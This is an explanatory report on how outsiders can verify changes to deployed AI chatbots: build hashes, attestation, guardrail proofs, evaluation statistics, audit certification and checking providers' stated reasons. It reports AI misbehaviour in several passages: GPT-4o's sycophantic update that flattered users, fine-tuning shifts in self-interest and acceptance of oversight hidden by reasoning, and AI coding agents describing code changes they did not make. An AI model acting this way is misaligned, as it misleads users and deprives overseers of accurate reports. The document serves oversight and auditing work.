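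But a verifier whose log contained only build hashes could have identified the wrong cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, the rewrite would have been among the latest entries, so the verifier would naturally have suspected it. The log would not have shown the load-balancing change, which sharply increased the misrouting. Routing and load balancing therefore need their own fields. The software around the model does too, because the caching bug in Claude Code in spring 2026 did not affect Anthropic's inference layer and would not have shown up in a hash of the serving build alone.

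### Why one build can give different answers

A verifier who asks a chatbot the ibuprofen question on Monday and again on Tuesday may get differently worded answers from the same build. Random sampling is one reason, but the answers can differ even if the software always picks the most probable token.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 1,000 and 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters. A tiny difference can decide which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and every later token may then change.

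This can happen even if the chip itself doesn't behave randomly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that a GPU can multiply the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times and get identical results. The variation comes from other people's requests. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches to save time, and the size of a batch depends on what else has arrived. The GPU's software divides up the additions according to that size, so the same question can go through a different order of additions each time.

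*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times, although the software always chose the top-ranked token. In models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, other users' requests can affect which subnetworks a token reaches.

Engineers can remove much of this variation. *CoRun* (2026) lists several serving systems that use routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, and proposes its own method based on padding. Another approach is to recheck a token only when the leading candidates' scores are so close that rounding could have changed the choice. Karvonen and colleagues note that on fixed hardware with fully deterministic software, a verifier could rerun a request once and check for an exact match. Most commercial services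 mix chip types and software versions, so a verifier will usually have to use statistics to distinguish normal variation from a real change.

### Tying a hash to source code

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. To achieve this, developers have to fix the version of every tool and remove things like timestamps. The hash then identifies a particular version of the source. A verifier with access to the source behind both hashes in entry 4127 could compare the two versions and easily recognise an edited comment.

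The same idea can apply to model weights. Providers often serve a quantized copy, which stores the weights in a coarser number format to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines the case where the developer signs the original weights but users run a quantized copy. An independent party can repeat the conversion and compare hashes if the conversion gives identical results on every machine. The check assumes that the original weights are trustworthy.

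If the source is secret, the provider can instead supply a build attestation, which is a signed statement that a particular build system produced this file from a particular version of the source. An auditor who has privately inspected that version can then tell the public which hash the findings apply to. If the provider signs for its own build system, the attestation is still only the provider's claim.

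*Attestable Audit* (2026) reduces the need to trust the provider by using a trusted execution environment. This is an isolated part of a computer whose hardware hashes the program it loads and signs a statement about it. In one of the paper's examples, the serving software is open source but the weights are secret. The server hashes its loaded weights and includes the hash in the signed statement. Outsiders can trust the hash because they can read the code that computed it, and an auditor can attach signed test results to the same hash.

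These methods establish where a file came from. None of them would have exposed the compiler fault of August 2025, because recompiling the same source with the same compiler would have reproduced the fault.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple went further with Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In its 2024 announcement, quoted on the German technology site ComputerBase, Apple promised to publish a hash of all the code running on the service in an append-only log, along with the software images. A user's device will send data only to a server that can attest to running publicly listed software. This connects the hash to the live server before any data leaves the device, whereas an ordinary log helps only if somebody checks it later.

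Researchers can download the images and run them in a virtual environment, but a compiled image is much harder to read than source code. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out that the images lack the function names that would help a reader, that Apple has released only part of the source, and that its builds aren't reproducible. Outsiders therefore can't recompile the source to confirm that it matches the images.

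Dittmar and colleagues found that the live service didn't behave like the published source. Each request carries a long-lived token, which shows that the device may use the service, and a token meant for one use. In the published source, the server checks the long-lived token's signature. When they overwrote that signature with zeros, the live service still answered, which suggests that the check exists but is switched off. They could also use a "one-time" token two to five times. The practical danger is limited because an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. But as with X's recommender code, the published source doesn't show which parts the live service runs.

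Tests with benchmark questions also found the same model running on the service from December 2025 to early March 2026, even though a new model was announced in January. A reader who relied on the announcement might have dated the change too early.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the service's extension to Google's data centres and Nvidia's GPUs. Apple promised to publish all the binaries for these machines too, and it keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's compromised key shouldn't be enough to make a phone accept a false attestation. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview period, so the first machines may not have had all of them.

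### Testing the old build against the new one

To test a new build, a verifier should first run the old build at least twice on a fixed set of prompts and measure how much its answers vary between runs. If the new build's answers differ from the old build's by about the same amount, the new build probably behaves much like the old one on those prompts.

Comparing individual tokens is usually more sensitive than comparing benchmark scores. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method for this that works even when the software samples at random. Many engines pick a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the tester knows the seed, the number that generates the noise, they can work out which token a trusted copy of the model would have picked. They then calculate

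$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t} + T g_{t})$$

where *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the trusted copy's score for token *i*, *g<sub>i</sub>* is the noise, *T* is the temperature, and *t* is the token that the tested system actually produced. If the two systems agree, *δ* is zero. A small value suggests that rounding tipped a near tie, and repeated large values suggest that something is wrong.

In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the system was running as specified. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly distinguished the specified model from a copy quantized to 4 bits. It was less reliable at detecting a small change in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1, when the normal variation came from two different kinds of GPU. A tester should therefore compare old and new builds separately on each type of hardware, because differences between chips can hide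 a real change.

The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. For a closed model, the provider or an auditor with access has to run the test. The test conditions should also match real use, because the 2025 compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, and a test that sent one prompt at a time might have missed it.

In *RTP-LLM* (2026), Alibaba describes a similar process for its own engine. When engineers change a shared component, the team retests the existing setups that depend on it, including those for models unrelated to the change. Each test case specifies the model, settings and hardware. The team also checks for missing baselines and invalid measurements, since an incomplete report can look like a pass. A build that passes goes to a limited part of the live service, where engineers compare its error rate, abnormal outputs and speed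 with the current version's. A summary of those comparisons would add far more information to a log entry than the hash does.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system that links a program's hash to an individual answer. The developer puts an open-source guardrail, a program that checks an AI agent's inputs and outputs, inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware hashes the guardrail program as it loads. The developer's private agent then runs under the guardrail's control. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash and a hash of the user's request and the answer.

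A user can compute the expected hash from the public code and compare it with the signed one. If they match, the declared guardrail program ran when the system produced that answer. In simulated attacks, this check detected every change to the guardrail, the statement or the answer.

The guardrails and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower inside the isolated environment, and producing each signed statement took another tenth of a second. The computer needed for it cost about 18 times as much as a basic one, but still only about 19 cents an hour.

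The proven guardrail wasn't very good. On real user prompts, the content-safety model Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.56 for unsafe content. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, with recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56$$

The guardrail missed 46% of the unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. A user could therefore have a valid proof that the guardrail ran on an answer, even though the answer was harmful and the guardrail missed it. And because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can keep testing against it until they find a way to evade it. The paper warns developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

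The experiments have another weakness that matters for a configuration log. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, which the program inside the protected environment called over the internet. The signed hash covered the code that made the call but not Llama Guard's weights. The service's operator could have swapped the model without changing the hash, so a verifier should always ask exactly which files a hash covers.

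### How voting machines and cars handle software changes

A new hash doesn't show how significant a change is, so someone still has to decide which changes deserve attention. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which runs a voluntary certification programme for voting systems, sets criteria for minor software changes in *NOC 19-01* (2019). A change is "de minimis" if it won't materially alter the system's reliability, functionality, capability or operation. A change with an identifiable potential to affect performance or compliance can never qualify. Before even a minor change takes effect, the manufacturer must submit it to an accredited laboratory for endorsement and to the EAC for approval. According to a summary it posted in 2025, the EAC allows this lighter process so that manufacturers can respond quickly to cybersecurity threats and changing local requirements.

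The lighter route can still be slow. EAC (2026) records that a manufacturer submitted a replacement memory card for two systems on 10 March 2026 and got approval on 22 July, 134 days later. By comparison, Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in 84 days. A provider that releases serving builds every few days couldn't work under such a process unless the reviewer approved categories of change in advance.

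Cars are closer to AI services, because manufacturers update them remotely after sale. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) provides for an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of another UN regulation, such as one on steering. The identifier covers only the software relevant to a car's approval under that other regulation. A software glossary by itemis explains that the manufacturer must be able to show which software versions each identifier covers, and must assess whether each update affects the existing approval. The manufacturer makes the first judgement, but its system for managing updates must be approved before the car can be.

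Unlike a hash, an RXSWIN relates a change to something a regulator cares about. An AI provider could do the same by, for example, giving one identifier to the software that affects the biology safeguards and another to the software that selects tokens. However, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports that the vehicle manufacturers' association doubted the value of adding these identifiers to every UN regulation.

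Both schemes depend on someone recognising in advance which changes could matter. A reviewer would surely have sent Anthropic's rewritten token selection for full testing, but the load-balancing change of 29 August looked routine to Anthropic's own engineers and might well have passed as minor.

### The hash in entry 4127

A verifier cannot conclude anything about behaviour from the two hashes alone. The new build could be a security patch that changes no answers, or it could affect behaviour more than the changes to the prompt line and the threshold combined.

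The provider should first say what the hash covers. If the build also runs the biology classifier, a change in numerical precision could move a request's score from 0.601 to 0.599, and the request would then pass the new threshold. The verifier needs a list of the differences between the builds, along with either the source or a statement from an auditor who has read it. If the provider says only a comment changed, a reproducible build would let the auditor confirm this without testing any answers.

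Otherwise the provider or auditor should run the new build with the old prompt and the old threshold, on each type of chip in use. Suppose they send 1,000 medication questions to the old build twice, and the stated dose differs between the runs in four cases. If the new build's doses differ from the old build's in five cases, the hospital pharmacist has little reason to worry about the new build. If they differ in 40, somebody should read those 40 answers before patients use the new build.

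## Judging the evaluation results attached to a change

Suppose the provider attaches one sentence to entry 4127: "Internal evaluations found no significant regressions." A verifier can conclude almost nothing from it. The provider may have asked 50 questions or 50,000, and it may not have asked any about medicines. "No significant regressions" may mean only that the test was too small to find one.

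### What a usable result states

A verifier needs six things from an evaluation result. The right-hand column gives an invented example for the chatbot's dosage answers.

| What the result must state | Example for entry 4127 |
|---|---|
| The exact configurations tested | Hashes of the full configurations before and after the entry, with reasoning effort at "high" |
| The test set and its size | 1,000 questions about ordinary doses from users who mention a risk factor, such as an ulcer |
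| Old and new scores on the same questions | A suitable caution in 700 answers before and 670 after; 65 answers lost the caution and 35 gained it |
| The uncertainty | A fall of 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 5 |
| The margin of harm, fixed in advance | A fall of 2 points or more is unacceptable |
| Who ran the test | The provider's staff, on questions that an outside auditor chose |

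The confidence interval is the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well. Here it excludes zero, so the fall is probably real. It also extends well past the 2-point fall the provider said it would tolerate, so the change fails. The test compared the whole old configuration with the whole new one, so the pharmacist learns that patients who mention a risk factor get fewer cautions, but not which of the three diffs is responsible.

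The provider has to set the margin before it runs the test. Otherwise, if the score falls by 1.8 points, the provider can then choose a margin of 2 points and call the fall acceptable.

The description of the configuration has to include settings that seem to have little to do with safety. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers to safety questions looked no worse after training on advice that was three-quarters harmful than after training on correct advice alone. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

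A provider that tested only with reasoning on would have missed the damage. A later logged change that only lowered the reasoning effort could then expose it, and a verifier would naturally blame that change instead of the earlier training.

Evaluations should also report a separate score for each kind of behaviour. In a preliminary run that covered seven kinds, Kaplan found clear shifts in two, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, while the overall score didn't change. Similarly, the 3% drop linked to Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code appeared only when the company ran a broader set of tests.

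### How many questions a test needs

In the example, the share of answers with a suitable caution fell from 70% to 67%. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a fall if it is real (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions, which for these targets becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

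where *δ* is the fall to be detected, here 0.03, and *V* measures how much the difference between the two versions varies from question to question. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

If each version answers its own random sample of questions, the variances of the two scores add up:

$$V = 0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.67 \times 0.33 \approx 0.431$$

That gives about 3,750 questions per version. If both versions answer the same questions and one result in ten differs between them, *V* is 0.10 − 0.03², or about 0.099, and about 860 questions are enough. Fewer are needed because most of the variation in question difficulty cancels out when both versions answer the same questions.

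Comparing the results question by question also narrows the interval. With 1,000 shared questions, it gives the fall of 1 to 5 points shown in the table. A reader who has only the two percentages must treat them as separate samples, and the interval then runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 1, so a fall that is clear in the provider's data would look inconclusive in its published summary. The counts of answers that got better and worse are therefore worth requesting even when the provider won't release the questions.

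The share of results that change may be higher than one in ten. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) is a related study of methods that make models cheaper to run. It reports two runs of an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B on the same 40 hard problems, in which the outcome differed on nine. The model solved 19 of the 27 mathematical problems in the first run and 15 in the second. If a similar share of results, 22%, differs between versions, detecting the 3-point fall takes about 1,900 questions.

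Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In one of his examples with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against lowering the temperature to make answers steadier, because that changes the behaviour under test.

The formula requires the number of independent questions. A hundred questions, each worded ten ways, don't count as 1,000, because a model that gets one version wrong will probably get the others wrong too. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) was about three times as large after he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage.

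Rare failures need different arithmetic. Suppose the tester asks 3,000 dosage questions and the new configuration never gives a dangerous dose. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is

$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the verifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, no failures in *n* trials puts the upper limit at 3/*n*, so thirty clean answers are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. If the chatbot gets 100,000 such questions a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean about 100 dangerous answers a day. The bound holds only if the test questions resemble the ones that patients ask.

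### "No significant difference" and shown equivalence

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none large enough to matter or because the test is too small to detect one. To tell which, the verifier has to compare the interval with the margin. In the invented results below, the margin is 2 points and one in ten results changes.

| Questions | Observed change | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Fall of 2 points ruled out? |
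|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.0 | −4.7 to +2.7 | No | No |
| 2,000 | −0.2 | −1.4 to +1.0 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |

A provider could report "no significant difference" for the test with 200 questions, even though the data are compatible with a fall of more than 4 points. The test with 10,000 questions detected a real but acceptably small decline. If providers only have to report the absence of significant differences, the easiest way to comply is to run small tests.

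Kaplan treats two versions as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies inside a margin fixed in advance. This amounts to two one-sided tests, one that rules out a harmful fall and one that rules out an equally large rise. Both directions matter for the dosage line, because the pharmacist also doesn't want patients to be overwhelmed by needless warnings.

Kaplan set an equivalence margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.01 points above the 16-bit original over 220 prompts, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.12, which is good evidence of equivalence. On the 40 Chinese prompts it scored 0.16 points lower, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.10. Kaplan's table of results marks English prose as equivalent and Chinese as undetermined. It is a better guide than his abstract, which describes the 4-bit output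 as indistinguishable from the original in both languages.

The study also included a faster way of generating text that was equivalent to the original over all prompts combined but significantly worse on the Chinese ones, by 0.31 points. With so many combinations of method and subject, one such result could easily be due to chance. A hospital with many Chinese-speaking patients should still ask for a larger test in Chinese before it relies on the overall result.

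### Many small changes that each pass

Suppose each of ten successive changes lowers a chatbot's share of suitable cautions by 1 point, and each passes an honestly run test that allows a drop of up to 2 points. The share has then fallen by 10 points in total, though no entry in the log looks wrong.

The remedy is to compare each new configuration with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor, and to limit how far results may fall below the reference. The last configuration an outside auditor examined is a sensible reference. The provider has to keep that configuration working, including the old serving build and classifier, which costs money and becomes harder as hardware changes.

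Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a provider runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level on a system that hasn't changed, the chance of at least one significant result is about 64%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A verifier who sees one bad score among many should ask for the test to be repeated on new questions before drawing a conclusion.

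### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the tests run before the release.

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually. One added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

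Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, where OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared them with the rest, people seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no sycophancy evaluation. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update.

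By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. An outsider who tested GPT-4o that Monday could have reached either version and would have needed the log to know that the system prompt had also changed.

In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later one, it said it would add sycophancy evaluations, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and try some updates on volunteers first. It also admitted that its release notes had said too little, and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

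OpenAI's 24 April update changed the model's weights, so a log of configuration alone would have contained only the emergency change to the system prompt. If the log had also covered model versions and included OpenAI's test results for the update, a verifier would probably have concluded that the update was an improvement. Larger samples would have made things worse, because more precise estimates of the wrong quantities would have increased the verifier's confidence in the release.

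A careful verifier could have found two reasons for doubt. First, OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in A/B tests, and it had just trained the model to get better ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way. Second, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A verifier who compared it with a full list of the tests would have noticed that none covered sycophancy.

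This is easy to say in hindsight. Every list of tests has gaps, and "slightly off" is a weak reason to hold back an update that users like. Still, a log entry that named every test and included the testers' comments would have given the verifier something to ask about, unlike a set of good scores.

### Tying a result to the logged configuration

All of this assumes that the provider ran the test on the configuration it logged. A provider could test at a threshold of 0.50 and deploy at 0.60, by mistake or on purpose.

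The easiest safeguard to add is a signed test attestation. The tester signs a statement containing the scores, the date, and hashes of the full configuration, the test questions and the scoring code. The tester can keep the questions secret and still prove later which ones they used. This takes almost no extra work, but the verifier has to trust that the signer ran the test.

Secure hardware removes much of the need for that trust. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which the provider encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts its test, and both send them to a trusted execution environment. The protected program decrypts and hashes the model and the test, runs the test, and produces a signed statement that links the hashes to the score. This statement then goes into a public log. The process keeps the questions hidden from the provider and the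 weights hidden from the auditor. When a user later sends a request, the hardware can also sign a statement that the reply came from the model with that score.

The prototype ran on ordinary processors without a GPU at 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. It used a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B so that the model would fit into the protected memory. The copy scored 51.4% on 500 knowledge questions and the 16-bit model on the GPU scored 58.9%, though the two setups also differed in context size. The scheme can prove that one file is a quantized copy of another but not that the copy behaves like the original, so a provider that serves the original would also need an equivalence test between the two.

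Protected GPUs have since greatly reduced the overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. In *PAL\*M* (2026), Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues built a system on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. The system signs statements about evaluations, fine-tuning and chat sessions, with an overhead below 11% for common operations. Schnabl and colleagues noted that 2025 hardware could not protect a model spread over several GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's newer systems also encrypt the links between GPUs.

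The verifier still has to trust the chip makers. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as described. They exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections, and leave it to other defences to stop a chip from leaking its keys through side channels.

A cryptographic proof avoids dependence on the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model without revealing it, and attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented one such system, FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times.

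The time needed to prove a model's computation has fallen quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token. It proves a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents.

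Proving a test is affordable, though proving every answer would still be too expensive for most services. At Solberg's price, proving the 860-question test on both versions would cost about $110 and take one GPU about 44 hours.

That price is for an open model, since Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge and would gradually leak secret weights. The proofs also cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences between machines. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the 16-bit model on the most probable token at 86.3% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard knowledge and maths tests. A provider that serves the ordinary model would therefore have proved the test scores of a slightly different model from the one it serves.

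FlashProve also uses a whole-number version. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks a single token by default, and the system doesn't check how the software sampled the answer.

*FlashProve-Next*, a separate project, is designed to cover the model as the provider serves it. Its commitment includes the hidden prompts, the number formats and the sampling rule, which would suit a configuration log. It checks only a random sample of the computation to save work. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. External classifiers need their own commitment, so a proof for the chatbot in entry 4127 wouldn't cover the biology threshold. The project has proved answers from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 450 seconds of GPU time, and has run parts of the method on larger models.

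For a large closed model, the realistic options for now are a signed attestation from an auditor who watched the test or a run on protected GPUs. None of these methods improves the test itself. OpenAI could have attached a valid proof to every good score that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o earned, and the proofs would not have revealed the sycophancy.

### When an earlier audit lapses

An audit report describes the system the auditor tested. If an auditor examined the chatbot in October and entry 4127 was logged in November, the hospital pharmacist needs to know which October findings still hold.

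*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes "live certification". Each certificate lists the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way the company offers the system to users, and defines in advance which changes count as material. When such a change occurs, the certificate is automatically flagged or downgraded until someone reviews it. An entry in a configuration log could trigger the flag or downgrade.

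The table applies this to an invented audit from October.

| Finding in October | Conditions it rests on | Status after entry 4127 |
|---|---|---|
| The biology classifier catches at least 90% of harmful requests | Classifier version, threshold of 0.50 | Suspended until the auditor measures recall at 0.60 |
| The chatbot cautions patients who mention a risk factor | Full system prompt, model, serving build | Suspended until a new test of dosage answers |
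| The chatbot answers questions about tax law accurately | Full system prompt, model, serving build | Flagged until the new configuration passes a short equivalence test |
| Two employees must approve any access to the weights | The company's access rules | Still valid |

Brundage and colleagues want the frequency of checks to match the speed of change. Auditors might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review new releases as they happen, and use software to monitor the configuration and the API's behaviour continuously. They point out that certified organisations in information security and aviation already have to keep meeting the conditions of their certificates, but AI systems may change far more often, and sometimes subtly.

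Deciding which changes are material is the hard part. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on how large a change in capability should require a new certification, whereas financial auditors have materiality thresholds. They also warn auditors against overreacting. If every new build hash suspended every finding about behaviour, a provider releasing builds every few days would almost never have a valid certificate, and customers would learn to ignore the suspensions.

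An equivalence test that the auditor and provider agree on in advance would solve part of this. For each finding, the auditor keeps a secret set of questions, along with a margin and the October configuration's scores. After a new build, software runs the questions and restores the finding if the whole confidence interval for the difference in scores lies inside the margin. Each build is compared with the October configuration, so small losses can't accumulate unnoticed. The auditor would need to replace the questions regularly, since a provider that sees them often enough can tune the system to them.

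The 3-point fall in the invented result at the start of this section exceeds the 2-point margin, which is enough to keep the dosage finding suspended. The pharmacist should therefore stop relying on the October report for patients with ulcers or kidney disease, even if everything else in it still holds.

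## Checking stated reasons and plain-language summaries

Many people who open a configuration log will read the provider's explanation and skip the test results. An explanation of entry 4127 could contain three different texts:

- **A reason:** "Users with everyday health questions were complaining about blocked requests."
- **A technical description:** "We raised the biology classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.60."
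- **A behavioural summary:** "The classifier will flag fewer harmless questions."

A verifier checks the stated reason against records from before the change, the technical description against the diff, and the behavioural summary against the system's answers. These checks only work if some finding could contradict the text. A quick test is whether the provider could attach the same sentence to the opposite change. "Improved safety and reliability" could describe raising a threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 or lowering it from 0.60 to 0.50, so a verifier learns nothing from it.

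### Turning a slogan into a prediction

To make the phrase checkable, the provider has to add a population, a direction, a size and a date:

- **Reliability:** "By 15 December, the classifier will flag at most 0.3% of harmless requests from app users, down from 1%."
- **Safety:** "On the same date, it will still flag at least 94% of the harmful requests in our biology test set, compared with 95% before the change."

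In the invented figures for entry 4127, the false-positive rate falls to 0.2% and recall falls to 85%, so the first prediction is right and the second is wrong. Neither result would have contradicted the claim of "improved safety and reliability".

A provider that reports an improvement should say which population it applies to, because an average can improve while many individual results get worse. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of two small open models, Llama and Qwen. Overall accuracy rose, but 21% of the benchmark questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen showed a reliable change, and the newer version answered many of these worse. The subjects that improved and declined also differed between the two models. Those updates changed the weights, so a configuration change may affect fewer individual results.

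### Reasons that can turn out false

Software developers have long attached short explanations, called commit messages, to their code changes. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, read 1,597 of them from five popular Java projects and checked whether each one explained what had changed and why. About 56% explained both, 28% left out only the reason, 12% left out only the description of the change, and the rest left out both. The least informative messages included "Polish" and "minor changes in test". The researchers didn't require a reason where it was obvious, as with a corrected typo, and they didn't check whether the stated reasons were true.

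They then sorted the reasons in 252 of the better messages by form. About a fifth of the messages described the error that had prompted the change, which was the most common form. The table adapts some of these forms to a configuration log.

| Form of reason | Invented example | What could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| A problem | "The classifier was blocking everyday health questions" | Counts of blocked questions from before the change |
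| An outdated component | "The old library no longer gets security updates" | The library's support schedule |
| An objective | "To cut false positives to 0.2%" | The false-positive rate after the change |
| An earlier change | "The retrained classifier scores requests on a new scale" | No earlier entry for a retrained classifier |

Even a true reason may be incomplete. A provider that switches to a faster serving build because users complained about delays may also save money. Outsiders can't establish which motive counted for more, but they can ask what result would make the provider reverse the change. Anthropic said it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because the program sometimes seemed frozen. It could also have said what result would lead it to restore the earlier default.

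Tian and colleagues left out 52 messages because each covered several changes at once. Entry 4127 also covers several changes, so it needs three reasons.

### How well descriptions match the change

A description can also omit what matters to the reader. *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases* (Modrzejewski, Rokita and Neumann, 2026) examined 56 audio software projects. It looked for modules (files of code that other programs can load) that disappeared between releases, since a program that relies on one may stop working. Only 8.9% of the removals seemed to appear by name in the release notes, and a hand check for coincidental matches lowered the estimate to 4.3%.

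Some notes announced a removal in different words. For 30% of the removals, at least two of the three language models that read the notes found an announcement, though nobody checked most of those judgements. Two of the researchers each read the notes for 50 releases and disagreed about how many stated a reason, with one finding 8 and the other 16. A log should therefore have a separate field for the reason, so that readers don't have to decide whether a sentence counts as one.

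Omissions from a summary do less damage when the log includes the diff, because a reader can still see the new prompt line. For a serving build, the description may be all the reader has. Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that software can list removed modules automatically, and a provider could list the components of a new build the same way.

Descriptions can also claim changes that nobody made. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 proposed code changes with descriptions written by AI agents. They found a serious mismatch in 1.7%, with rates from 0.4% to 8.7% depending on the agent. The figure is rough because their automatic score missed 45% of the mismatches that human annotators identified in a validation sample. Of the 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions they classified, 45%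 claimed changes that weren't in the code, 22% understated the scope, and 19% were boilerplate or unfinished.

Other evidence is more favourable to the agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were, on average, at least as similar in meaning to the code as people's. But similarity scores mostly measure whether two texts are about the same thing, so a false claim about the right subject can score well. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described single changes better than people did but summarised groups of changes worse. If that holds for configuration logs, an AI-written summary of a month's entries needs more checking than a summary of one diff.

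### Can a language model catch a false description?

In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether six open models could tell if a commit message matched its code. They used 52,127 messages and made about 20,000 of them false, for example by changing "add" to "remove", naming the wrong component, or replacing the stated purpose of the change.

On average, the models caught 64% of the false messages and wrongly flagged 14% of the true ones. The paper's abstract reverses the two success rates, giving the higher one for false messages. Only the figures given here fit the paper's detection rates for each type of falsehood, weighted by the number of messages.

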